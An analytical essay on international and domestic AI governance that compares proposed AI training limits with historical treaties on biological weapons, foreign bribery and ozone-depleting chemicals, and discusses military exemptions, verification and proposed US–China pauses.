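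The breach was therefore a serious danger, but it put the countries that complied at very little competitive disadvantage. If the United States had kept its programme, it would have had more weapons it didn't want, and the Soviet programme would have been just as dangerous. Complying with a safety rule can be the right choice even when some countries break it. The treaty's supporters could still fairly complain that it needed inspections.

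### What carries over to AI

Biopreparat could look civilian because the same laboratories, equipment and scientists can serve medicine or weapons. The problem is greater with AI, because the same chips can train a customer-service model or one that attacks foreign networks, and sometimes one model does both. However, a frontier training run needs a very large data centre with a visible power supply, which is harder to hide than a laboratory. Whether that is enough to police an agreement depends on verification methods that governments have not yet tried.

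The Soviet case also shows that officials may not comply with an agreement their leader has signed. Soviet military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo about the programme. Yeltsin promised to dismiss the people who had run it, but left them in their posts. A Chinese or American president could sign an AI agreement in good faith and be just as badly informed about a classified project.

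Mistrust can persist even when one side complies. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological work. After Nixon's announcement, they had a double agent claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme, and they stopped only in 1971. In his testimony, Leitenberg concludes from interviews with Soviet officials that the deception did not affect the decision to break the treaty. In their book, he and Zilinskas accept that it may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. An AI agreement could produce the same belief without any deception, because a rival that knows about classified military projects can't tell whether they respect the limit.

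Nuclear weapons made the Soviet advantage in biological weapons nearly worthless, but they would do much less to offset an advantage in AI. A biological weapon is useful only in an attack, and an attack invites retaliation. A state with a better secret AI model could use it every day for spying, code-breaking, weapons design or building the next model, and its rivals might never notice. Nixon also gave up weapons his military hardly valued. No large government places so little value on AI, so a state would give up more by keeping a promise to hold back, and gain more by breaking it, than it would with biological weapons.

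Speed is the other large difference. The Soviet programme broke the treaty for more than 14 years before the defection. The AI Futures Project thinks China could catch up in about a year if American developers stopped, so even finding a secret AI programme after two years might be too late.

Secrecy would slow a cheat down somewhat. A hidden programme earns nothing from customers and can't hire openly. If everyone else has stopped, it also has less and less new work to copy, as in Gan's catch-up formula. Leitenberg notes that virtually every research direction of the Soviet programme after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969. A cheat that was already in the lead wouldn't need others' work to copy.

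### Exemptions in the European rules

A government that exempts its own AI programmes from approval rules doesn't have to hide them to avoid those rules. Such exemptions are common in safety law. The Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei uses as a model for AI approval, certifies civil aircraft, while the American armed forces judge the airworthiness of their own aircraft. This doesn't handicap Boeing in selling airliners, because the Air Force doesn't compete for airline customers.

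*Article 2* of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems that are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it can cover a private contractor as well as a ministry. Because that purpose must be exclusive, the act still applies to a system that a company sells to both an army and a bank.

*Recital 24*, in the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, gives the reasons for exempting military and national security systems. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and defence is subject to public international law. These reasons concern who has the authority to regulate, not whether military AI is safe. Under the same recital, a military system becomes subject to the act if someone later uses it for civilian purposes, law enforcement or public security.

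According to a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, national security, which is exempt, is hard to separate in practice from public security, which is not. If an intelligence service and a police force both use the same system to look for terrorists, its use may be exempt for the intelligence service but covered for the police.

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights (2024) excludes defence entirely: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." A country need not apply the convention to work that protects its national security interests, but that work must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The article also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

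The convention does apply to other public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, so a welfare office has duties that an army doesn't. It sets principles and doesn't require anyone to approve a model, so the exemptions don't currently put other developers at a disadvantage. They matter as precedents, because governments negotiating a future limit on AI development would probably ask for the same exemptions. The Soviet programme could also have begun as permitted research, since the negotiators had dropped the research ban.

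### What the American bills leave out

The FRONTIER Act has no general exemption for companies that supply the military. A company that trains frontier models for commercial customers keeps its duties when it also works for the Pentagon. But the text that the US House of Representatives published in July makes room for government work in three places:

- A frontier model must be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A model that a government laboratory trained for its own use would probably fall outside.
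- The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government.
- A developer can delay its public report on a model that it deploys under national security confidentiality. It must still send the report to the Commerce Department by the day of deployment.

If a company adapted its newest model for a classified military network, and the change was large enough to need a new report, Commerce officials would read the report, but the public would see it only if the company later deployed that model without the secrecy obligations. A lawful military attack on a foreign power grid using the model would not justify an emergency order, but the Secretary of Commerce could still issue one if the model escaped the developer's control in the developer's own laboratory.

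Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no other exclusion for military or intelligence work in its summary of the bill. The arrangement mainly keeps some information secret and protects some uses, so it is narrower than the EU AI Act's exemption, which covers the whole system.

MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes three other bills, by Democratic senators, that address the military directly. Adam Schiff's would require formal reviews before the Pentagon develops or fields AI-enabled autonomous weapons, and new reviews when their capabilities change significantly. Kirsten Gillibrand's would restrict AI in nuclear weapons, domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Elissa Slotkin's would require human authorisation for lethal strikes. Schiff's bill comes closest to an approval rule for the state, but the Pentagon would review itself. All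 three deal mostly with how the military uses AI, and none limits how capable a military model may become.

Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the bill would direct the defence secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The Pentagon would learn more about its suppliers, but it would not have to answer to another department.

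### What is known about state programmes in 2026

The American military mostly uses models that companies have built. In March, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* described a plan to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models. Until then, models on classified networks could process secret documents but could not be trained on them. Training would take place in accredited data centres, the Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would rarely see it. Officials intended to test the training on unclassified data first.

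In May, the Pentagon signed agreements to put advanced AI on its classified networks. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, SpaceX and Reflection, some of which supply models and others mainly chips or data centres. In June, Trump signed a memorandum telling military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By September, officials were describing early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

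These reports describe a government that adapts commercial models, and none describes it training a frontier model from scratch. They don't establish how much computing power the military versions use, how much better those versions are than the public ones, or whether an intelligence agency has a separate project. The public may also be learning less than before. On Trump's orders, the Pentagon renamed its central AI office, which is now the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts want the renamed office to publish the kind of information its predecessor did.

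Much of the public evidence about the Chinese military's AI is indirect. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army had adapted an older version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, for military intelligence work. The Pentagon lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies because it judges that they have ties to the military, but the listing doesn't show that either company builds AI for the military.

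American licensing records give some idea of the computing power involved. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. About a quarter of them, 225,000, were for Tencent and Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted its H200 shipments to China. The Commerce Department approved these sales even though another US department links some of the buyers to the Chinese military.

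It is unclear from this how much computing power the Chinese military controls, whether it trains large models itself, or whether it gets commercial models before the public does. China's filing rule wouldn't reveal any of this, because it exempts research and internal use.

In both countries, the visible state programmes depend heavily on companies, so the state is a less independent competitor than the phrase "secret programme" suggests. If a common rule delays a model's public release, the military can use the model in the meantime, and the developers bound by the rule lose nothing to their own government. But if a rule stopped development and exempted military work, a company with a Pentagon contract could keep its engineers and data centres working on military versions and later apply what they learned to its commercial models. Companies without such contracts would have to wait, so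 an exemption meant to protect the country from foreign rivals would handicap some of its own developers.

### When the approver is also the customer

Competition between suppliers matters more because the Pentagon helps choose which models the government reviews. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, helps run the classified tests under the order of 2 June. The Pentagon also buys AI from some of the companies whose models undergo those tests.

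Officials in this position might be too lenient with a company whose next model their department needs, or too strict with one that has refused them something. The Pentagon applied its supply-chain label to Anthropic after the company objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous lethal weapons. The government also moved to end some of Anthropic's contracts. Anthropic sued in California and Washington, alleging unlawful retaliation, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth refused to reconsider the label. In September, the Pentagon expected to have moved all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

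The Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, imposed the June suspension of Anthropic's two strongest models, and officials also restricted OpenAI, a Pentagon supplier, that month. This counts against treating the suspension as simple favouritism or as part of Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Still, a company that needs approval can't easily tell whether officials are judging its model or its record as a supplier, so it may choose not to refuse a military request.

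Early access creates another conflict because the National Security Agency both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. If it uses a new model to find a serious flaw in widely used software, it can help the maker fix the flaw or keep quiet and exploit it. A longer review would give the agency more time with a capability that nobody outside the review has. The order encourages repair by setting up a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws. Mondaq notes that the Treasury coordinates the clearinghouse, which gives a department without a spying mission some influence over how the flaws are handled.

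The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, because for two decades it both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory role to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The FRONTIER Act would partly separate the functions by giving its emergency powers to the Commerce Department, which doesn't run weapons programmes.

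The Pentagon could still drop a supplier or call it a security risk. The bill's licensed assessors would have to be independent of the AI industry, and the Comptroller General would report on their independence every year. But an assessor could meet that requirement while earning most of its income from the military. Requiring independence from the government's AI buyers too would close this gap, though it would leave fewer people to do the work, because many experts in testing dangerous models have security clearances and government contracts.

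Even an independent approver can judge only the models that the law covers. Legislators could apply the same limit to every large training run, whoever pays for it, and have staff with security clearances inspect the military ones in secret. That would stop companies from using defence contracts to get around a domestic pause. Secret inspections would be much less convincing to Beijing, which would have only Washington's word that the Pentagon's contractors had stopped too.

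## Treaties on foreign bribery and ozone-depleting chemicals

Two older treaties, one on bribing foreign officials and the other on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, set out to remove a competitive handicap by binding more of the competitors. Both times, the United States restricted its own companies first, the companies complained about foreign rivals, and other countries later accepted a similar rule. Neither treaty requires companies to get permission for each act, as an approval rule would, but researchers have measured what competitors outside the treaties did.

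### An American ban on foreign bribes

In the mid-1970s, more than 400 American companies admitted making questionable or illegal payments abroad. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which made it a crime for an American company to bribe a foreign official to win business. The act applied to all American exporters, so it put none of them at a disadvantage to another. But French and German companies could still pay bribes, and in Germany the bribes were even tax-deductible.

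Hines (1995), in *Forbidden Payment*, compared American business in bribe-prone countries before and after the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. Direct investment, capital per worker, joint ventures and aircraft exports all fell sharply. Hines concluded that the law had weakened American firms' competitive position without doing much to reduce bribery.

Other economists doubted the size of the effect. John Graham had found in 1984 that American companies' share of trade with corrupt countries had not suffered in the law's first years. Shang-Jin Wei found in 1997 that American investors avoided corrupt countries, but no more than investors from other rich countries, whose governments still allowed foreign bribes. Enforcement was also very light: *The Political Economy of the FCPA* (2017) counts only 52 enforcement actions by the end of 2000, or about two a year. A few prosecutions can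 frighten many executives, but other changes after 1977 may have caused part of the decline.

American companies lobbied for a decade to weaken the act. Gutterman explains in *Easier Done Than Said* that they failed partly because nobody wanted to defend bribery in public. In 1988, Congress relaxed some details, kept the ban and told the president to negotiate a similar one with other rich countries.

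### The convention and the exporters outside it

The negotiations led to the Anti-Bribery Convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Governments signed it in 1997, and it took effect in 1999. Each country that joins the convention must make it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials. Under Article 5, decisions to investigate or prosecute must not depend on the national economic interest.

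The convention bound most of the exporters that American companies had complained about. D'Souza's *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* puts the members' share of world exports at over 75 percent. The convention now has 46 members, but China, India and Singapore have not joined. Taiwan can hardly join any international organisation because of its dispute with China.

Not all members enforce the convention. They review one another's laws, but the reviews had little force until 2010, when a third phase began to examine whether governments punished their companies. *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2026) counts 259 cases brought by members in the five years before 2010 and 641 in the five years after. A few countries brought most of the cases. In 2013, the head of the OECD admitted that over half of the members had done little or nothing.

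### Foreign firms in Vietnam

Vietnam is a good place to study the convention because its largest foreign investors include two members, Japan and South Korea, and two non-members, Taiwan and Singapore. *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky, 2017) used seven annual surveys of foreign firms there, with 10,064 responses in all, and focused on the 5,689 firms that had entered after 2005.

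They couldn't simply ask about bribes, because the convention gave firms from member countries a new reason to lie. They used a list instead:

1. A random half of the firms received a list of three innocent ways to speed up registration, such as hiring a local law firm. Each firm gave only the number of them it had used.
2. The other half received the same list with a fourth item, paying an informal charge.
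3. The difference between the two averages is the share of firms that paid. The averages were 1.629 and 1.882, so about 25 percent had paid a bribe.

Jensen and Malesky then compared firms that registered before and after the stricter reviews began:

| Home country | Share paying bribes before 2010 | Share paying bribes from 2010 | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members of the convention | 30% | 22% | −8 |
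| Outsiders | 21% | 27% | +6 |

Adjusted for survey year, industry and type of firm, bribery by members' firms fell by an estimated 19.3 points relative to bribery by outsiders' firms. About three quarters of that effect is a 14.4-point rise in bribery by outsiders' firms. Bribery by members' firms itself fell by only about 5 points.

Jensen and Malesky assume that members' firms would also have bribed more without the convention, because Vietnam's economy was growing fast and officials had more to sell. If they are right, the convention prevented a large increase in bribery by members' firms. But if outsiders bribed more because members' firms had stopped, the convention caused part of the increase in outsiders' bribery. In a separate post, Jensen and Malesky said they had not expected that increase and could not explain it, though they suggested that officials might have demanded more from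 outsiders to make up for lost income.

Members' firms made up 59 percent of the foreign investors. With that weighting, the figures in the table imply that bribery fell by about 2 points overall, while the adjusted figures imply that it rose by about 3.

Enforcement at home reduced bribery. Among firms from countries that investigated or punished at least some of it, bribery fell by about 8 points, or 22.5 points relative to firms from countries outside the treaty. Firms from countries that signed but did nothing kept bribing at the old rate. Signing may still have restrained them a little, since bribery by firms from outside the treaty rose over the same period.

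The study has several weaknesses. Only about a quarter of the foreign firms approached answered the survey. The list counted hiring a law firm as innocent, so it missed bribes that law firms paid for their clients. Jensen and Malesky also couldn't tell when firms paid bribes for government contracts, where lost business would matter most to an American exporter.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a regulated activity moves to, or grows among, those a rule doesn't bind. In *"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes*, Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) model it as a result of ordinary competition. In their model, firms decide whether to enter a foreign market, with or without a bribe, and each firm earns less as more enter.

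In a simplified example with invented numbers, a market is worth 120 a year, shared equally among the firms in it, and a firm must pay a bribe of 25 to enter. Four firms enter and earn 30 each, since a fifth would cut each share to 24. Two of the four come from member countries. The convention then adds an expected punishment of 20, which raises those two firms' cost to 45, and they leave. If at least two more firms from non-member countries are ready to enter, two do, and four firms pay bribes as before. If only one is ready, the number falls to three. The convention therefore reduces bribery more when fewer competitors are outside it.

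Chapman and colleagues tested parts of this on eight annual surveys from Vietnam. After 2010, the share of new firms and capital coming from members that enforced the convention fell, while the share from other countries rose. Firms from enforcing countries also became more likely to let a Vietnamese subcontractor pay the bribe, which hid the offence. *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?*, a summary of the project from the Duke Center for International Development, describes the rise among outsiders as large enough to offset the fall among members. But Chapman and colleagues had no direct measure of how strongly members' firms competed with outsiders, and they studied only Vietnam, where that competition is intense.

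Crippa and colleagues have since tested the idea worldwide. They collected 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery between 2000 and 2019 and kept the 658 that came to light outside the company's home country, because otherwise a country that prosecutes its own companies more often would look more corrupt. They found that, six years after a country entered the stricter reviews, the gap in bribery between its firms and outside firms had fallen by 135 percent of its firms' previous average number of cases. The fall can exceed 100 percent only because the figure compares two groups, so it includes any increase among outside firms.

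To separate the two effects, they measured how much a country's firms competed with unbound firms in each foreign market, based on how similar their exports were and how much the unbound countries sold there. They assumed that no leakage happens where competition is low, and that members' firms comply equally everywhere:

| Competition from unbound firms | Fall in members' bribery | Rise in outsiders' bribery |
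| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 100% | 0 (assumed) |
| Medium | 100% | 43% |
| High | 100% | 186% |

The percentages are shares of the average number of cases before the stricter reviews. Where competition was highest, outsiders added almost two cases for each one that members' firms gave up. This estimate is fragile because the average was 0.0007 cases a year for each pair of countries, or about one case a year for every 1,400 pairs, so a few cases can change the result. Exposed cases are only a fraction of all bribes, and the second assumption may be wrong, since a firm that faces unbound rivals has more reason to cheat. Malesky is a co-author of all three studies, though their data and methods differ. Overall, the evidence supports the direction of the effect more strongly than its size.

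The convention probably handicapped the firms it binds in the most corrupt countries, but not everywhere. Crippa studied investments by 3,871 firms between 2006 and 2011. Firms bound by the convention were 52 percent less likely than others to invest in extremely corrupt countries, but 27 percent more likely to invest in moderately corrupt ones, possibly because a manager who would go to prison at home can refuse a bribe more convincingly, which helps wherever officials will do business without one.

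### The American enforcement pause

American prosecutors pursued foreign bribery much more actively after 2000. Since 1998, the law had also allowed them to charge foreign companies whose bribery had some connection to the United States, often a modest one. In 2008, the German company Siemens paid American authorities about $800 million in a bribery case. Rose-Ackerman and Hunt (2012) describe a backlash from American business against this stricter enforcement.

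On 10 February 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening new cases under the act for 180 days, with possible exceptions, and to review existing ones. He argued in the order that excessive enforcement damaged American competitiveness. This repeated the complaint of the 1980s, although most of the rival countries in that complaint now had foreign bribery laws of their own.

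In April 2025, the Justice Department dropped its case against two former executives of the technology company Cognizant. In June, the department directed prosecutors in new guidelines to consider whether a bribe had deprived identifiable American companies of a fair chance to compete, and to prioritize cases involving drug cartels or national security. Enforcement then resumed more narrowly. That autumn, prosecutors charged the parent company of the voting machine maker Smartmatic, and the Guatemalan telephone company Comcel agreed to pay about $118 million.

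The pause is hard to reconcile with Article 5 of the convention, which forbids members to let economic interest influence prosecutions. It may not have helped American companies much. Congress did not repeal the law, and a later administration can prosecute bribes paid during the pause if the limitation period has not expired, so a cautious company would not start paying them. Britain, France and Switzerland announced a joint anti-bribery taskforce in March 2025. American prosecutors had also been punishing foreign rivals, so the pause removed one of the few threats to companies from countries outside the convention. Crippa and colleagues would rather bring more countries into the convention and make all of them enforce it. Nobody has yet published a good estimate of the pause's effect on bribery.

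### The ozone treaty's trade ban and fund

Regulation of ozone-depleting chemicals began in a similar way. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, while most of Europe kept using them. American producers opposed further rules at home, but in 1986 their lobby group accepted the idea of an international limit.

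Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in 1989. Its original members agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, and later amendments turned this into a ban. The negotiators expected factories to move to countries outside the treaty, so Article 4 restricted trade with them in stages:

1. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members.
2. From 1993, they could not export CFCs to non-members.
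3. From 1993, most members also stopped importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, from non-members.
4. Members would consider a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards that factories had cleaned with the chemicals. They decided in 1993 that this was impractical.

A country outside the treaty could escape these measures by showing that it followed the rules. Taiwan, which couldn't join, cut its use of CFCs to do so. South Korea, which exported large amounts of electronics, joined in 1992.

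The trade ban alone did not satisfy poorer countries, which had caused little of the damage and wanted cheap refrigerators. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply. China and India still had not joined in 1990, when members created a fund to pay the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. The fund started with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member had joined.

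### Why joining paid

The economist Scott Barrett used the protocol to explain when a treaty can survive without a world government to enforce it. He calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In a 1994 article, he shows that such treaties usually achieve little when cooperation matters most.

To see why, suppose there are 100 countries. Each time a country shows restraint, it loses 5 and every country, including that one, gains 2.

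- With three members, each gets 6 − 5 = 1. If one leaves, the other two would get 4 − 5 = −1 each, so they also give up, and the country that left gets nothing. All three therefore stay.
- With four members, each gets 8 − 5 = 3. If one leaves, the other three still gain from continuing, and the country that left gets 6 for free. So it leaves.

The treaty stays at three members, although each country would get 195 if all 100 took part.

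Now suppose that trade with each other country is worth 0.1, and members refuse to trade with outsiders. A country that joins loses a net 3 from its restraint (5 minus its own benefit of 2), plus its trade with the remaining outsiders. A country that stays out loses its trade with the members. If 65 of the other 99 countries have joined, a country loses 6.5 by staying out and 6.4 by joining, so it joins. Each new member strengthens the incentive for the rest to join, and eventually all of them do.

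With fewer than 65 members, the same ban keeps countries out, so a treaty with a trade ban should not take effect until it has enough members. The Montreal Protocol required at least 11 ratifications from countries that accounted for two thirds of the world's CFC use before it could take effect. If trade with each country were worth only 0.01, though, no number of members would persuade the rest to join.

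Barrett's argument fits the history, but it is hard to show how much the trade ban contributed. Members almost never had to use it against an important country, because nearly all of those countries joined. The fund and cheaper substitutes also arrived in the same years. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, was also developing replacements that a worldwide ban would help it sell.

The United States had a strong reason to act even if other countries did not. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring the country benefits of about $3.6 trillion at a cost of $21 billion, figures that Barrett reproduces. If the United States had cut its use alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion for the same cost. Foreign competition could have made acting alone unfair to American producers, but the benefits to the country would still have far exceeded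 the cost.

### CFC-11 from eastern China

The ban on CFCs became worldwide in 2010. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling about half as fast as before 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, or about 25 percent, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the north. Changes in air circulation could explain up to half of the apparent rise in emissions.

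Finding the source took longer. In July 2018, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group in London, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. In May 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues published measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. They used wind data and the concentration of the gas to estimate where it came from. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, which accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. They couldn't locate the rest because the network of stations didn't cover much of the world.

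Chinese officials inspected foam makers and reported closing illegal production sites. Global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about their 2008–2012 level. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found in 2021 that emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level, and judged that the world had probably avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

The illegal producers were companies breaking Chinese law, whereas the state ran the Soviet biological weapons programme. Membership of the treaty helped to end the breach, because the Chinese government had promised to stop such production and had to answer to the other members. But the trade ban did not prevent the breach, since Article 4 applies to countries outside the treaty. The factories saved money by using a cheaper chemical, and their customers could not easily tell.

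### Conditions for AI

A country outside the bribery convention keeps its access to members' markets, and its firms may win contracts that members' firms have given up, whereas a country outside the Montreal Protocol would have lost trade with nearly every other country.

| | Foreign bribery | Ozone | An AI approval rule shared by some countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of staying outside | Possible gain in contracts | Loss of trade with members | A head start, unless members withhold something valuable |
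| Help for members that find the rule costly | None | A fund and ten extra years | Not decided |
| How a breach comes to light | Prosecutors, whistleblowers and rivals | Measurements of the air, from anywhere | Inspections, chip records, power use and informers |
| Time from breach to proof | Often many years | About six years for CFC-11 | Unknown |
| Who suffers from a breach | Mostly the country where the official works | Everyone | Possibly everyone |

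The bribery convention is the closer guide if members adopt a common rule on AI and take no action against countries that don't join. The leakage studies then suggest looking at markets where bound and unbound developers sell to the same customers. American and Chinese developers already do so in the United States, where DoorDash uses models from both countries. American chatbots are absent from China, so American developers have little business there to lose. Weak enforcement would also matter, because a member that tested its developers' models strictly would put them at a disadvantage to developers in a member country that signed but didn't enforce the rule. The United States claims that its enforcement of bribery rules has handicapped its exporters in this way.

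The effects of leakage could vary more in AI than in bribery. A Vietnamese official who gets a bribe from a Taiwanese firm instead of a Japanese one does about the same harm. In AI, the danger may hardly change if customers move from an American model under review to a weaker Chinese one that anyone can already download. But if a developer outside the rules uses its extra sales to train a more dangerous model, the harm could reach every country, and the comparison with ozone becomes more useful.

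The ozone treaty is a guide only if members can withhold something that outsiders need. Advanced chips are the best candidate because few companies can make them, and published models are the worst because anyone can copy them. The chip controls in Amodei's coalition of democracies resemble the treaty's Article 4. But South Korea could regain its trade by joining the treaty, while a coalition of democracies would not admit China merely for following the same safety rules. Denying chips to a country that can't join slows it down without giving it a reason to accept the rules. Chip exporters would also have to give up sales, which the American government has at times preferred to allow.

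With only two leading countries, Barrett's condition means that if one has accepted the rule, the other gains by joining only if exclusion would hurt it more than restraint. Exclusion would do a lot of harm to a follower that copies much of its progress from the leader and needs foreign chips, but little to one with its own chips and research. The choice also depends on how each government judges the danger, because a government that expected a catastrophe would want restraint even without the threat of exclusion, much as the American government did with ozone.

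Substitutes would make agreement easier. Refrigerator makers could replace CFCs with another gas, and DuPont could sell it. A company that must delay a model has no comparable substitute to sell, unless safety research produces models that are safer and equally capable.

Inspectors would also have to detect breaches of AI approval rules quickly. Scientists could sample the air from Jeju without China's permission, but they needed about six years to trace the extra CFC-11 to a region. That delay was tolerable because the damage grew slowly and the ozone layer could still recover. An AI training run leaves no chemical trace for a station abroad to collect. Its data centre is easier to find than a small foam factory, but a follower might catch up in about a year. Inspectors would therefore have to find a forbidden run within months, and the other members would have to be able to respond before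 it ended.

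## Proposed pauses between the United States and China

An agreement between the United States and China would bind nearly all the leading AI developers, so it is where shared rules are most likely to remove the competitive handicap. Researchers have published two detailed proposals for one. Both would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every intellectual task, and both rely on inspections because neither government would take the other's word.

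### Plan A

Plan A, introduced in the AI Futures Project's July 2026 post *AI 2040*, is a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The scenario assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, while other countries cheat whenever it benefits them. The plan is therefore meant to show that a deal could hold, not that Washington would offer one.

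Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) sets out the steps. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post and some of Plan A, speaks only for himself in the post.

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
2. They trace the existing chips through customer records and the electricity that large data centres use. The group expects them to find 98.5 percent.
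3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.
4. From the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba train stronger models under a ceiling that both countries raise together.
5. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at the level of the most brilliant humans. Researchers use those models to work on safety until about 2040.

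Other countries would join as observers with little say. They would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

Plan A also requires developers to publish their research, which its supporters call total research transparency. The main reason, according to Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, is that people could identify dangerous research and stop it. Publication would also make it harder for a company to hide a breakthrough from its rivals.

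### The treaty draft of November 2025

The other proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, limit training by computing power:

- Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model.
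- A developer needs approval and monitoring for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.
- Smaller runs are free.

The middle band is a full approval rule. The ban starts at one hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's computing-power threshold. It would have stopped models that are already public, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models.

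To enforce the limits, the members would find existing chips, track new ones and monitor how data centres use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At a realistic 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, 16 chips would need about two years to complete a training run of the banned size, but only a week to complete one that requires approval. The ban would therefore be much easier to enforce than the approval rule.

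The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement, and the proposal calls for every other country to join too. It estimates that a pause by the United States alone would gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the two countries without the rest would probably gain a couple of years. Members would offer other states security guarantees and access to computing power, and press reluctant ones with sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips. As a last resort, members would disrupt a dangerous project.

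The draft treats research in the opposite way from Plan A. MIRI's *Summary* points out that better algorithms and hardware make it easier to train a lethal AI, so the draft would restrict research that leads toward superintelligence or weakens the inspections. Officials would enforce this through interviews and whistleblowers.

Both approaches have a serious weakness. Under the treaty, governments would have to police ideas, which are much easier to hide than chips. Under Plan A, everyone could read the ideas, including countries and groups outside the agreement. A commenter in *ai 2040 plan a*, on the Alignment Forum, worries that people could use published techniques to make existing open-weight models dangerously capable. Nobody can recall those models, so each useful paper would increase the danger. The commenter also thinks Plan A's supporters overstate how far publication would discourage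 research, because the first to use an idea still gains.

### A ceiling removes the leader's lead

The argument that a rule binding everyone handicaps no one assumes that the rule keeps the countries in the same relative positions. Freezing both countries where they stand does this. Under a shared ceiling, however, the country behind can keep working until it reaches the limit, while the leader waits there.

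Plan A's supporters recognize that it would end the American lead. Alexander gives this as a reason for China to sign, since China is losing the race and "an enforced tie would be in their favor". Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their own proposal. An agreement could therefore weaken the United States' position relative to China even if both sides fully complied. Americans might accept this to avoid a catastrophe, but they would be giving something up, contrary to the reply.

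A freeze would keep the American lead but offer China less. Negotiators would have to find terms between the two proposals, and neither proposal shows which terms both governments would accept.

### Why states would sign and why they would leave

Finke (2026) asks how a limit on training should end in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement, that the United States is about seven months ahead, and that a few other states could develop frontier AI on a smaller scale.

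On this account, states sign because they fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or more. Beliefs like that led governments to accept international nuclear inspections, which they might otherwise have rejected as an intrusion. A less fearful government will care more about being free to leave the agreement, and may not sign without that freedom.

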